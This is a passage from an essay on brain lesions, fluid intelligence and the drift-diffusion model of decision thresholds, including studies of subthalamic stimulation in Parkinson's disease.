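3. They made a similar map for language from scans of 220 people who read sentences and lists of made-up words.
4. They estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the damage from age and a reading test, and compared it with the patient's present score.

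The correlation between weighted damage and the change in fluid intelligence was −0.304 for the multiple-demand network and 0.043 for the language system. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to lose more fluid intelligence, but this damage accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients. Damage to the connections between regions may explain some of the rest.

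Woolgar and colleagues then reported a double dissociation. They tested verbal fluency by asking patients to list words beginning with a given letter. Damage to the language system predicted poorer fluency, with a correlation of −0.275, and damage to the multiple-demand network did not. But they had first removed from the fluency scores everything that fluid intelligence could predict. The two abilities were correlated at 0.412, so this removed what they shared. That was a reasonable way to find what language damage contributes, but the result doesn't show that people can list words without the multiple-demand network. The study also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, which left out many of the patients with the worst language impairments.

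Other results support the idea of a shared system but differ on its extent. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) found that loss of fluid intelligence predicts deficits in several classic tests of frontal-lobe function, but not in a task closer to everyday life. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) found that general intelligence in 241 patients depended on frontal and parietal regions and on the white matter that connects regions. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, which compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a different test, found impairment only after frontal damage, especially on the right. The role of the parietal regions is therefore still disputed.

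A search for double dissociations would tend to miss such a system, but researchers found it by measuring the amount of damage and several abilities together. They were looking for losses, though, so their studies could identify a hub but were not designed to detect a tradeoff.

### The decision threshold

Psychologists have a well-developed model of one tradeoff, between speed and accuracy. A person who has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right can answer quickly and make more mistakes, or wait and make fewer. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise added at every moment. The person answers when the total reaches +a, which gives the right answer, or −a, which gives the wrong one. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second and the total starts at zero, then

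accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

The drift depends on how good the evidence is and how well the person uses it. The threshold a is how much evidence the person requires.

| Change | a | v | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Threshold halved | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Drift halved | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
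| Threshold doubled | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 s |
| Drift doubled | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Threshold set to zero | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 s |
| Drift set to zero | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |

The threshold is a tradeoff variable, because raising it makes decisions more accurate but slower. The drift is a shared variable but not a tradeoff variable, because raising it makes decisions both more accurate and faster. A researcher who measured only accuracy couldn't tell the two apart, because halving either one lowers accuracy to 73 per cent and setting either to zero lowers it to chance. But a person whose threshold is halved has become hasty, while a person whose drift is halved has lost some ability to judge the dots.

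Decision times distinguish a halved threshold from a halved drift. Both changes make decisions less accurate, but halving the threshold makes them faster and halving the drift makes them slower. Together with the intact system, the two halved versions form a reversed association of the kind that Dunn and Kirsner described, so no single quantity can explain both changes. A researcher can also calculate the threshold, a, and the drift, v, from the scores. Accuracy of 73 per cent implies that av is 0.5, and a mean time of 0.92 seconds then implies that a/v is 2, so a must be 1 and v must be 0.5. Real response times also include the time needed to see the dots and move a hand, so researchers usually fit the model to the whole spread of response times.

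Combining speed and accuracy into one score would hide the threshold's effect again. Suppose a pause of 4.2 seconds follows each decision, and the person wants as many correct answers per minute as possible. The best threshold is then almost exactly 1. Lowering it by 10 per cent reduces accuracy by about 2 points and decision time by 15 per cent, but reduces correct answers per minute by only about 0.2 per cent. Lowering the drift by 10 per cent reduces correct answers per minute by about 3 per cent. The threshold looks unimportant for the same reason that s did in the toy network.

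The fluid intelligence scores could be ambiguous in a similar way, because both tests Woolgar and colleagues used were timed. A patient who had become more cautious might finish fewer puzzles without being any worse at solving them.

### Hasty choices during brain stimulation

The best evidence for a decision threshold in the human brain comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons treat some of them by implanting an electrode that continuously stimulates the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The stimulation improves movement but can make patients impulsive.

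Frank and colleagues studied this impulsiveness in 2007. People normally slow down when they have to choose between two options of similar value, but patients with the stimulator switched on sped up. Parkinson's medication didn't have this effect, but it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes. Frank and colleagues concluded from this double dissociation that the two treatments cause impulsiveness through separate mechanisms. The dissociation alone didn't show that stimulation changes a threshold, because that interpretation needed a model of how people decide.

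Cavanagh and colleagues fitted such a model in 2011. More activity over the middle of the frontal lobes went with a higher threshold during difficult choices when the stimulator was off, but with a lower threshold when it was on. The review *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* describes stimulation as lowering the threshold, so that decisions end too soon.

Stimulation changes the threshold mainly in one direction, but recordings provide evidence from natural variation in both directions. Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, found that trial-to-trial changes in the nucleus's slow rhythms predicted changes in the threshold before people responded, and that the relation depended on how cautious they were being. The effect of stimulation also depends on its timing. In *Mechanisms Underlying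 Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, researchers switched the current on and off while patients were deciding, and only stimulation during one short period of deliberation reduced the usual slowing on difficult trials. Averaging over all moments of stimulation could have underestimated the effect.

The results also depend on the conditions of the task. In some circumstances, a person's threshold falls as a decision takes longer. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* that stimulation didn't affect this fall in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward. A researcher who used only that task would have had little reason to connect the subthalamic nucleus with control of the threshold.

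The subthalamic nucleus affects more than the threshold. In *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, Branam, Gold and Ding (2024) stimulated it in healthy monkeys and found changes in the accumulation of evidence as well as in the threshold. The threshold may also depend on other structures. The review of the drift-diffusion model describes a study in which stimulating the internal part of the globus pallidus seemed to affect both accumulation and the threshold. Researchers could still identify the threshold as a tradeoff variable because they measured both speed and accuracy and had a model that predicted how each would change.
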